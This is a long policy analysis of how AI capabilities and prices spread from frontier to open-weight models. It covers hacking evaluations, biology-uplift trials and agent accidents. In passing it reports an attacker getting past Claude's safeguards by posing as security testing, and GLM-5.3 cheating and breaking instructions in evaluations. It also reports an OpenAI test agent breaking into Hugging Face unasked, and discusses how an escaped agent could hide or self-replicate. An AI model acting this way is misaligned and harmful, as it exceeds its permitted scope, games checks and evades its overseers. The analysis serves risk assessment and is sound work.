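Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even rapidly growing budgets will eventually buy little advantage. They compare a leader whose spending rises every year with a "meek" developer whose budget stays the same. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) summarises a version in which both start with $1,000 and the leader's spending grows 3.6-fold a year.

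The argument uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of effective compute, *C*:

*L* = *A* · *C*⁻ᵅ

Here *A* and α are constants, and α is between 0 and 1. Let *s* be the yearly gain from chips and algorithms, which both developers share, and *g* the yearly growth in the leader's spending. After *t* years, the gap between them is

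Δ*L* = *A*(*C*₀*s*ᵗ)⁻ᵅ − *A*(*C*₀*s*ᵗ*g*ᵗ)⁻ᵅ.

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap between them eventually does too. The table shows this for *s* = 3, *g* = 3.6 and α = 0.154, a published value at which halving the loss takes 90 times as much compute. Losses are percentages of the starting loss.

| Year | Meek developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap | Meek loss divided by leader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
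| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 51 | 23 | 28 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 18 | 2.6 | 16 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 0.07 | 3.3 | 52 |

The gap grows for about four years and then closes, even though the leader is spending 366,000 times as much by year ten as at the start. Spending can't keep growing that fast, because a leader who started from $100 million would be spending more than the world's annual output in about 11 years. If the leader's spending levelled off, the gap would close sooner.

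Like the model from Pilz and colleagues, the argument assumes that both developers get the same improvements. But secrecy and advances that work best at scale favour the leader. The loss gap still closes eventually as long as the meek developer's effective compute keeps growing, but either factor could delay that for years.

A more serious problem, shown in the last column, is that the leader's relative advantage keeps growing as the gap closes. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) address this in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. The group includes all three researchers behind the original argument, and they now think the answer depends on how people measure performance.

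They call a measure "meek" if the difference between the two developers eventually disappears, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with a maximum, such as a test score out of 100, is meek because both developers end up close to it. A measure without a maximum is generally meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log *C*), which is extremely slow. Most such measures that people care about grow faster.

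The length of task a model can finish is one of these. Suppose a model fails each step of a task with probability ε, and a single failure ruins the task. The longest task it can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right can manage about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can manage about 690. Their scores on a test of single steps differ by less than one percentage point, but the second model can finish tasks ten times as long.

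The measure that matters depends on the use. A better chess program is valuable to someone who has to beat another program, but not to someone who only wants to beat humans, because a cheap phone can already beat the world champion. Fogelson and colleagues expect some fields to end up with many equally capable users and others with a few dominant ones.

This dispute matters less to the price of a fixed capability than it seems to. As in the earlier example, an existing capability can keep getting cheaper even while the leader gets further ahead.

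### The price of running a model

The price of running a model at fixed performance has also fallen very fast, but the rate again depends on the measure.

Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching an earlier model's performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent in the data, so they may not last. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports that matching GPT-4 on a set of unusual machine-learning problems cost about $0.60 a task in 2023, using GPT-4 itself, and $0.0014 with a later open-weight model.

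Price per token can mislead because a reasoning model may write many times more tokens to answer the same question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead measures the cost of running tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. At fixed performance, that cost fell fivefold to tenfold a year. Some of the fall came from cheaper hardware and some from competition, which lowers companies' margins. Looking only at open models and adjusting for falling hardware prices, the paper attributes a fall of about threefold a year to algorithms.

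That figure matches the older estimate for training, but partly by coincidence. The older estimate covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023, while this one covers running recent models. Developers could make either process more efficient without improving the other.

Customers who always buy the newest model won't notice most of this fall in price. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, divides models into price tiers and finds that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. An economy model today is much better than one from 2023, so these rates understate how quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper. The frontier itself has not become cheap to use. Flagship prices show almost no trend, because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models.

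Prices may keep falling because chips are also getting better at running AI agents. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

### A measurement that would narrow the range

Analysing more finished models won't settle the training rate, because outsiders rarely know how much compute, what data or which teacher a developer used. Both Ho and Patel and Han call for larger experiments. The most useful one would take a fixed capability, measured with a private test that developers can't tune for, and find the cheapest way to reach it with four packages:

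1. The training methods and data of 2023.
2. Today's methods with the data of 2023.
3. Today's methods and data, without any outputs from stronger models.
4. Today's methods and data, with distillation.

Comparing each package with the one before it would give separate gains for methods, data and distillation. Repeating the experiment at several budgets would show which gains grow with scale. The researchers would have to count post-training compute and record what each finished model costs to run when it passes the test. The third package would never be entirely free of AI writing, because recent web text already contains a lot of it.

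None of this requires a frontier developer's budget. A cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a training run of 10²³ operations in about three and a half days, assuming the chip speed used earlier to time Grok 4's run. Such a run would be 10,000 times the size of Patel and Han's biggest and about 1/5,000 the size of Grok 4's.

If distillation explains most of the difference between threefold and sixtyfold, followers' prices would depend heavily on whether leaders let customers use their best models. If better data explains most of it, prices would keep falling almost as fast without that access.

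## How far widely available models trail the frontier

The lag between frontier and open-weight models directly measures how long it takes somebody to reproduce a frontier capability and publish the result, which price estimates don't show. Recent estimates of the lag range from about two to ten months. Anyone relying on an adaptation buffer could patch a few essential systems in two months and most of them in ten.

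### How to compute a lag

An open model's lag is the number of days between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high on the same test. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview had reached the same level on 12 September 2024, so R1 was 130 days behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes this comparison for the main open releases since 2024, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Several of the best-known models were two to six months behind.

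After an open model is released, its lag behind the frontier grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published its weights in November 2026. On 3 December it was still the leading open model, and was 93 days behind. If each new open leader arrives *L* days behind and remains the leading open model for *T* days, the average lag is *L* + *T*/2. With *L* = 64 and *T* = 60, the average is 94 days. Defenders should plan around *L*, because attackers can download the model on the day it comes out.

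The estimated lag can also change by months depending on how the scores' margin of error is handled. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. GPT-5, released eight months before it, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before it, scored 153.5, so the score alone puts Kimi five to eight months behind. But Kimi's uncertainty range is 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, released the same week.

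Epoch AI resamples the test results many times and treats an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. This rule favors open models. Under it, they were on average four months behind between January and late May 2026, or 8 points on the index. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag on the same data is six months.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models had lagged by an average of three months and about 7 points since January 2023. The increase from three months to four is smaller than the two months the stricter rule adds, so it is only weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. A Mozilla report from September 2026 also put Chinese open models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

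### Public and private tests

The choice of test affects the measured lag even more than the rule does. A 2026 comparison of 17 tests measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing the same score. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight tests with private questions.

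This is probably because tuning to popular tests and leaked questions raise open models' scores more than closed models' scores. Both also distort price estimates. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own index. The lag on real work could be even longer, because practising test-like problems also raises scores on private tests.

Other biases make the gap on private tests look too long. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve a slightly degraded version. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to pass a threshold early by luck. Some of the private tests are only partly private. For the models of early 2026, four months looks too short an estimate of the gap in general ability, and ten may be somewhat too long.

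Estimates of the trend also differ. In the 17-test comparison, the gap was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) find that open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into eras, each with its own tests, and measure how long open models take to match the closed model that began the era. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the reasoning era, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the agent era. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

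Three eras are little evidence for that conclusion. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, and open models took six months to match it. The frontier has also advanced by the time an open model matches the first model of an era, so a shorter catch-up time doesn't necessarily mean a shorter lag behind the current best model. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their tests. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5, but they still prefer Fable for their own work.

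### What runs on one gaming card

These comparisons assume that the user can run the largest open models. In 2025, Epoch AI looked at which models someone could run at home on an RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that cost under $2,500. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, of which about 9 hold the text in progress and other overhead. A compressed model takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter, so the remaining 23 or so gigabytes can hold a model with roughly 40 billion parameters.

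The best models of that size matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 6.3 months on a composite index, just over seven months on each of two exam-style tests, and 12.4 months on a ranking based on which answers users prefer. Small models may lag most on the ranking because their developers often tune them for particular tests, so Epoch AI cautions that the lag in real use could be longer. On the same ranking, though, small models were gaining 125 points a year and frontier models 80.

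The data end in August 2025, so the lag may have changed. The estimate also assumes texts of about 8,000 tokens, but reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, which takes up more of the card's memory. By Epoch AI's formula, that would reduce the largest model that fits to about 25 billion parameters.

### The UK study of hacking

General indexes are a poor guide to any single dangerous ability. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of the lag in hacking alone. It tested two open models that were candidates for the most capable at hacking when released: GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai in June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April.

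One of the study's two parts used 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a piece of cryptography. A technically trained person with little security experience could do 18 of them. Another 25 required one to three years of experience, 19 required three to ten years, and 8 required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

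The other part, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps from first entry to full success. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even when it was new.

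AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier. Its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices. The last two columns cover only tasks that both models solved every time.

| Open model | Closed model | Open model's cost per network attempt | Closed model's cost per network attempt | Open model's cost per task | Closed model's cost per task |
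|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $46 | $85 | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.19 | $85 | $0.28 | $12.50 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far into the network than Opus 4.5, so the $1.19 is not the price of the same capability. Cost per task is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the savings are about 2.5-fold for GLM-5.2 and 45-fold for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But tasks that both models solve every time are probably the easier ones, so the saving on hard tasks could be quite different. AISI also ran the open models through other hosting companies, whose prices may vary.

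AISI lists several other limits. It made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may slightly underestimate their abilities. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI has fewer networks than tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't stay on track through a long job.

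The comparison also used closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would make similar jumps.

### Two new open models in one summer

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, and AISI tested it with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from the same simulated network and from ExploitBench, a public test built around 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack, which would let the attacker run any code they like on the target. The table adds figures for GLM-5.2 and the US average from The Decoder's *Kimi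 K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Complete attacks, out of 41 | Average step reached in the network, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 | 17 |
| Leading US closed models | 76% | 20 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, so the lag was about three months if one success is enough. No open model had yet succeeded in most of its attempts. Kimi K3 is 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, so a government that relied on that index would have underestimated the gap in exploit development.

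The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the weak result. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so a model distilled from Claude would have few examples to learn from. The explanation is plausible but unproven, and hacking isn't always the weak point of open models. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, while its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

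Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench at launch, more than double GLM-5.2's score. Both models have the same 700-billion-parameter base, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai attributes all the gains to more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments. An open developer had therefore closed much of the gap with the frontier in two months without pre-training a new model.

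Anthropic researchers tested GLM-5.3 in September and found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could about five months earlier (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the model as close to Mythos Preview but not level with it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for caution about releasing such abilities, so its judgement should be checked against other evidence.

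In a separate estimate for Epoch AI, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines several hacking tests and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced the result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. Six to seven months before that date is March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Nearly two of those months came after the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, so the lag at release was roughly four to five months, close to Anthropic's figure of five.

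A high score can still hide problems. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks, but that in separate evaluations it broke instructions and reached some correct answers by cheating. Results on real software are harder to dismiss. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used published security fixes to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox before the fixes had reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

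On this evidence, the best open model was about five months behind on building attacks when it came out. That falls within the range AISI measured in July, even though the closed models had made an unusually large jump in between.

### What a count of months leaves out

All these lags start on the day a closed model becomes public or its developer announces it, but the developer has usually had it for longer. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume Mythos finished in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable. Counting from the end of training would add four to seven months to the lag for these models.

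Those extra months help outside defenders only if the developer shares the model or warns them about it. A regulator worried about what happens inside the laboratory would count them as part of the leader's advantage. Open developers also have finished models they haven't yet published, so the gap between the best private systems on each side may be smaller than 114 or 218 days.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If the frontier gains *r* points a month and open models are *L* months behind, the gap is about *r* × *L* points. Epoch AI's figures for early 2026, a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months, imply a gain of 2 points a month. Claude Fable 5.1, released at the start of September, scores 166 on the same index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, a gain of 8 points in about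 ten weeks. One jump doesn't establish a trend, but if the frontier kept up that pace, a four-month lag would soon mean a gap of about 14 points.

Hacking tests show the same thing. AISI has built harder networks since The Last Ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the test, so ordinary customers would not get the same results.

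The size of the gap in ability matters most when an attacker with an open model faces a defender with a closed one, and much less when the defender uses no model, as with the hospital in Kapoor's example.

People who can download a model can't always run it. Compressed in the same way as the models in Epoch AI's gaming-card study, GLM-5.3 would take up about 378 gigabytes. Twelve RTX 5090 cards could hold it, with almost no memory left for the text being processed. The cards would cost about $30,000 at the 2025 price, plus the machines to connect them. Someone working at home therefore has to wait for a smaller model with the same ability.

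An attacker can avoid most of this hardware cost by renting chips by the hour or using a hosting company. A price of $1,000 per Firefox attack would stop very few serious criminals. The price of hardware mainly holds back people who can't pay or who don't want any company to see what they are doing. For a government worried about those people, the better measure is how far models that run on a gaming card trail the frontier.

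### Measurements that would settle it

The estimates disagree partly because each group tests different models on different questions and measures the lag from a different starting point. One evaluator could remove most of the disagreement by running every important model, open and closed, on the same private tests as soon as it is released. It would have to report when open and closed models first reach success rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, along with the cost per success. Testing the best small models on a single gaming graphics card would measure the lag for home users.

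Developers of closed models would also have to tell the evaluator, confidentially if necessary, when an internal model first passed each level. The evaluator would need separate tests for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, because AISI warns that its hacking results can't support conclusions about anything else.

The Zero Energy network already provides a way to check how far open models trail the frontier. Epoch AI was ranking GPT-6 Astra by October 2026. If open models are four to seven months behind, one of them should solve the network by about May 2027. If the lag is closer to the eight to ten months found in private tests, it will probably take until that summer. A single lucky run could come sooner, so AISI should publish the success rate as well as the date.

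## Which harms need the largest system and which need only a cheap one

An open model that trails the frontier by five months is a serious problem if it can already do the harm somebody has in mind. It is hardly a problem if the harm takes a million chips. The choice of what to track therefore depends on the harm, and in particular on what the person causing it would run short of. There are four main possibilities:

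- **Ability per copy.** The task is so hard that only a very capable model can do it, but one copy is enough.
- **Number of copies.** An ordinary model can do the task, but somebody has to run thousands of copies.
- **A lead over defenders.** The attack works only until the people on the other side have the same model, or have installed a fix.
- **Inputs outside AI.** The model can help, but the harm also takes laboratory skill, materials or control of an institution.

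### Break-ins through known weaknesses

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company found and stopped. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises the case in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. A Chinese state-sponsored group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as defensive testing by a security firm, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

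The group used a frontier model hosted by its developer, Anthropic. The group got one of the best models available without paying to train it, but Anthropic could notice the activity and cut it off. The case doesn't show that the group needed a frontier model, since it may only have picked the most convenient model.

Within a year, criminals and spies were doing similar work with much cheaper models. In July 2026 a Chinese engineer published ARTEX, a free tool in which AI agents look for ways into a computer network and then use them. The engineer meant it for organisations testing their own security. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that attackers have used it since at least August against banks, hospitals, governments and manufacturers around the world. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.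 In South Korea, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another attack, on customers of a cloud backup service, gave the attackers a way into the accounts of more than 2,250 other organisations.

ARTEX has no model of its own, so each user connects it to one. It works with Claude and GPT models, but investigators who examined attacker-controlled copies mostly found Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's low-cost Flash family. The FBI gives three reasons: these models are good enough, they are cheap, and they don't seem to refuse requests that look like security testing. The third reason matters regardless of price, because using a frontier model with strict safeguards takes an attacker extra time and effort. The model with the lowest price per token is therefore not always the best choice for an attacker.

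The ARTEX case is the strongest evidence so far that a harm people first saw with a frontier model needs only a cheap one. Nine months passed between Anthropic's disclosure and the first known abuse of ARTEX. That is longer than the four-to-seven-month lag AISI measured on hacking tests, perhaps because somebody also had to build the tool. The comparison is very rough, since attackers may have used cheap models earlier without anyone noticing.

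A cheap model can succeed here because ARTEX typically tries known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed, often in neglected systems such as old supplier portals. Attackers can also make up for a model's low ability with many attempts. In AISI's simulated network, an attempt cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, so $10,000 would buy about 8,400 attempts with DeepSeek or 118 with Claude. If DeepSeek succeeded once in 100 attempts, the attacker would get into 84 networks. Claude would have to succeed 71% of the time to match that.

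ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic, and in some cases security software stopped it from spreading to a victim's central servers. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Joe Lin, who runs an American company that builds hacking tools, as saying that ARTEX's users are "trading off on stealth" and depth for speed. Someone who will take money from any badly defended company can make that trade, but someone who wants one particular ministry's files can't, because they have no other target to turn to.

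Even so, US officials now think hackers tied to China probably used ARTEX in breaches of systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department, although it isn't clear how serious the breaches were. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) notes that Beijing routinely denies such accusations. We can't tell from the tool which model the hackers connected to it, so we can't conclude from this case whether a cheap model is enough against a well-defended target.

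ARTEX is also proving hard to withdraw. Its developer took down the public code on 8 October, but copies and a paid version remained, and in early November researchers could still find more than 1,600 control panels exposed on the internet. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift. "Super intelligence" is the bureau's term for AI.

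For ordinary computer break-ins, a regulator should track cheap models. To find out whether the same is true of targeted spying, investigators would have to record which model the attackers used in every serious intrusion. If attackers with frontier models kept breaking into systems where others failed, the capability of each copy would still matter.

### Flaws that nobody has fixed yet

An attack through a new flaw is different because somebody has to find the flaw first. In October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two serious flaws known together as PHP2Shell. Both had been in the code for more than a decade. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers had already found several of PHP's bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could see how to exploit them. In 2026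 a team at the security company Calif, working with AI, built working exploits.

The team told the PHP Foundation, which spent months getting fixes to the biggest web hosts before publishing them on 21 October. Many security experts expected a wave of mass break-ins to follow. It didn't come, at least not at first:

- By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026).
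- By 26 October, a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, as SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports. He had deliberately set up the decoys to be easy to attack. Another security company withdrew its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.
- By 29 October, the monitoring company GreyNoise had seen at least six successes, according to Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*. A second company, Dream, alleged that a Chinese group had broken into 24 firewalls, two of them in an environment affiliated with the US government.

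If Dream's account is right, it suggests that a lack of skill held attackers back more than a shortage of model copies did. The group started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed it to 240 that suited its exploit. It got into 24 and concentrated on two. Software can easily produce a list of 19,000, and more copies of a model would speed that up. But the group had built its exploit for one make of firewall, and dozens of experts had said that most attacks on these flaws would need such tailoring.

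Dream found traces of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and of two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Kimi. Nobody outside the group knows how much each contributed or how much the hackers did themselves.

The absence of a mass attack is weak evidence that cheap models can't manage one. The security firm Trail of Bits says it has an exploit that works reliably against standard servers, but it hasn't published it. There may have been no mass attack partly because the people able to build such an exploit chose not to release it. The biggest hosts also had their fixes early. But Amazon saw some exploitation before the flaws became public, so somebody had either stolen the details or found them independently. If somebody found them independently, the defenders' lead was already shorter than they thought.

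Frontier ability probably matters most for finding new flaws, and Mythos Preview found thousands. Exploiting a flaw gets cheaper almost as soon as it is found, because the discovery is information that others can use. Once somebody publishes a working exploit, anyone can run it without an AI model, and even a published fix helps a cheaper model build an attack, as GLM-5.3's $1,000 Firefox attacks showed. The same could happen with encryption. AsiaOne reports that in early December the US National Security Agency said discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate or widespread one. If one of those discoveries is a faster way to break a code, others could use the method without a frontier model once somebody writes it down.

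Monitoring frontier models therefore gives a regulator useful warning about new flaws, but restricting cheap copies does little once the details of a flaw are public. To measure how much ability the PHP exploits took, an evaluator could give the old PHP code and the 2024 bug reports to models of different ages and sizes, all with training that ended before October 2026, and see which of them build a working exploit. If a model that runs on one gaming card succeeded, the defenders' advantage in finding flaws would be much smaller than it looks.

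### Engineered viruses

One copy of a model is probably enough for someone trying to make a biological weapon. A person can read only so much advice on a laboratory procedure, and 2.5 million copies would not help them do the manual work. The open questions are how capable the copy has to be and how much a capable copy helps someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

On paper, frontier models help non-experts a lot. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, compared non-experts who used frontier models with others who had only the internet. Both groups wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean that 54% of the AI group did.

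The evidence that language models help people in the laboratory is weaker than the evidence that they help with instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial of this kind so far, in which novices did real laboratory work with or without access to language models. The main outcome was whether they completed a series of tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Access to the models did not raise the completion rate, but it made novices more likely to start a task and helped them get further through the procedures.

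Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. That makes sense for skills like keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

This is only slightly reassuring, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. If 5% of novices would succeed without AI and 10% with it, a trial would need over 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and over 2,000 in each to detect a rise from 5% to 7%. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones are considerably more capable.

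The two results are consistent if producing a written plan is only one of several barriers. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has a 20% chance of producing a workable plan, a 5% chance of having the laboratory skill and a 50% chance of getting the materials, which gives an overall chance of 0.5%. If AI raises the chance of a workable plan to 54%, the overall chance rises to 1.35%. The risk nearly triples, but the other two barriers still stop almost everyone.

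Trained biologists have already overcome the second barrier, so we can learn little about them from a trial of novices. AISI found models up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which is help a trained person could use. Evidence about people without a scientific or technical background is also limited. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based tasks, recruited only 10 of them, compared with 47 people who had such a background.

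Specialised models that predict or design biological molecules matter in biology as well as chatbots, and they can be small. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2 took about 3×10²¹ operations to train, less than a hundred-thousandth of Grok 4's total. Ten data-centre chips could do that in about ten days at the speed assumed earlier for Grok 4's run. Any measure of the largest training runs would miss a model of that size.

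On present evidence, tracking the largest systems is a poor way to prevent biological harm, except to forecast what information cheap models will soon provide. Inputs other than AI matter more, and while they remain scarce, only a few suppliers sell them, and those suppliers can refuse orders. A larger trial could change this assessment. It would include people with some training as well as novices, and would compare the best closed model with an open one that runs at home. If both models helped equally, tracking the largest systems would be of little use even for forecasting, because the capability would already have spread.

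### Agents that act outside their instructions

In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. This is the clearest recent case of an AI agent causing harm that nobody asked for. A policy aimed only at the spread of cheap capability would have missed the danger.

The known cases of such accidents are a biased sample, so they don't show that only the largest developers can cause them. A big company monitors its agents, has outside victims who complain, and comes under pressure to explain what happened. Someone who leaves an open-weight agent running on a rented server may never notice what it did and has little reason to tell anyone.

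A weaker agent would need three things to do the same. It would have to be able to break into systems, which ARTEX shows cheap models can do when a person sets the goal. It would have to go beyond its instructions, as GLM-5.3 did in Irregular's evaluations. And somebody would have to give it internet access and leave it unsupervised, which takes no special resources. This doesn't prove that a cheap agent would combine the three by accident. But if open models trail by four to seven months in hacking, an open model that matches the agents OpenAI was testing in July should appear between November 2026 and February 2027, or somewhat later if OpenAI was testing an unreleased model.

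The size of a deployment still affects how often accidents happen. Suppose one agent run in ten million ends in an accidental break-in. A company with 100 million runs a day would average ten break-ins a day, while a hobbyist with ten runs a day would average one about every 2,700 years. A million such hobbyists would together average one a day. The number of accidents depends on the total number of runs and how carefully people supervise them, and the largest deployments matter because each accounts for so many runs.

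An agent that escapes also needs somewhere to run. It can take its model with it, but GLM-5.3 is far too big for an ordinary office computer's memory. It can also leave the model where it is and send requests over the internet, but then the host can cut it off. A smaller model makes survival easier, because an agent whose model fits on one gaming card can hide on many more computers.

AISI has tested some of the skills involved, including self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers. The success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tasks were simplified, and AISI had no evidence of models attempting to self-replicate spontaneously. The Hugging Face incident came later and involved a different kind of behaviour, so it neither confirms nor overturns that finding.

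The more extreme scenario, in which a system quietly shapes the training of its successors, still requires a frontier developer, and no known incident has come close to it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warned in early December against letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, and called for independent evaluators with access to developers' internal systems.

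Companies that host open models could provide the most useful evidence about the smaller accidents. If they had to report agents that attacked outside systems without being told to, researchers could compare the rate per million runs with the rate at leading developers. A similar rate would mean that regulators have to worry about every widely used agent. A much lower rate among the open models would suggest that the cause lies in the most capable models or how their developers test them.

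### Concentrated power

Relative size matters most for concentrated power, because this harm depends on what one group can do that others can't, while the harms discussed so far depend on what a system can do. A person with eight chips can't replace a country's civil service with loyal AI systems, however good the model is.

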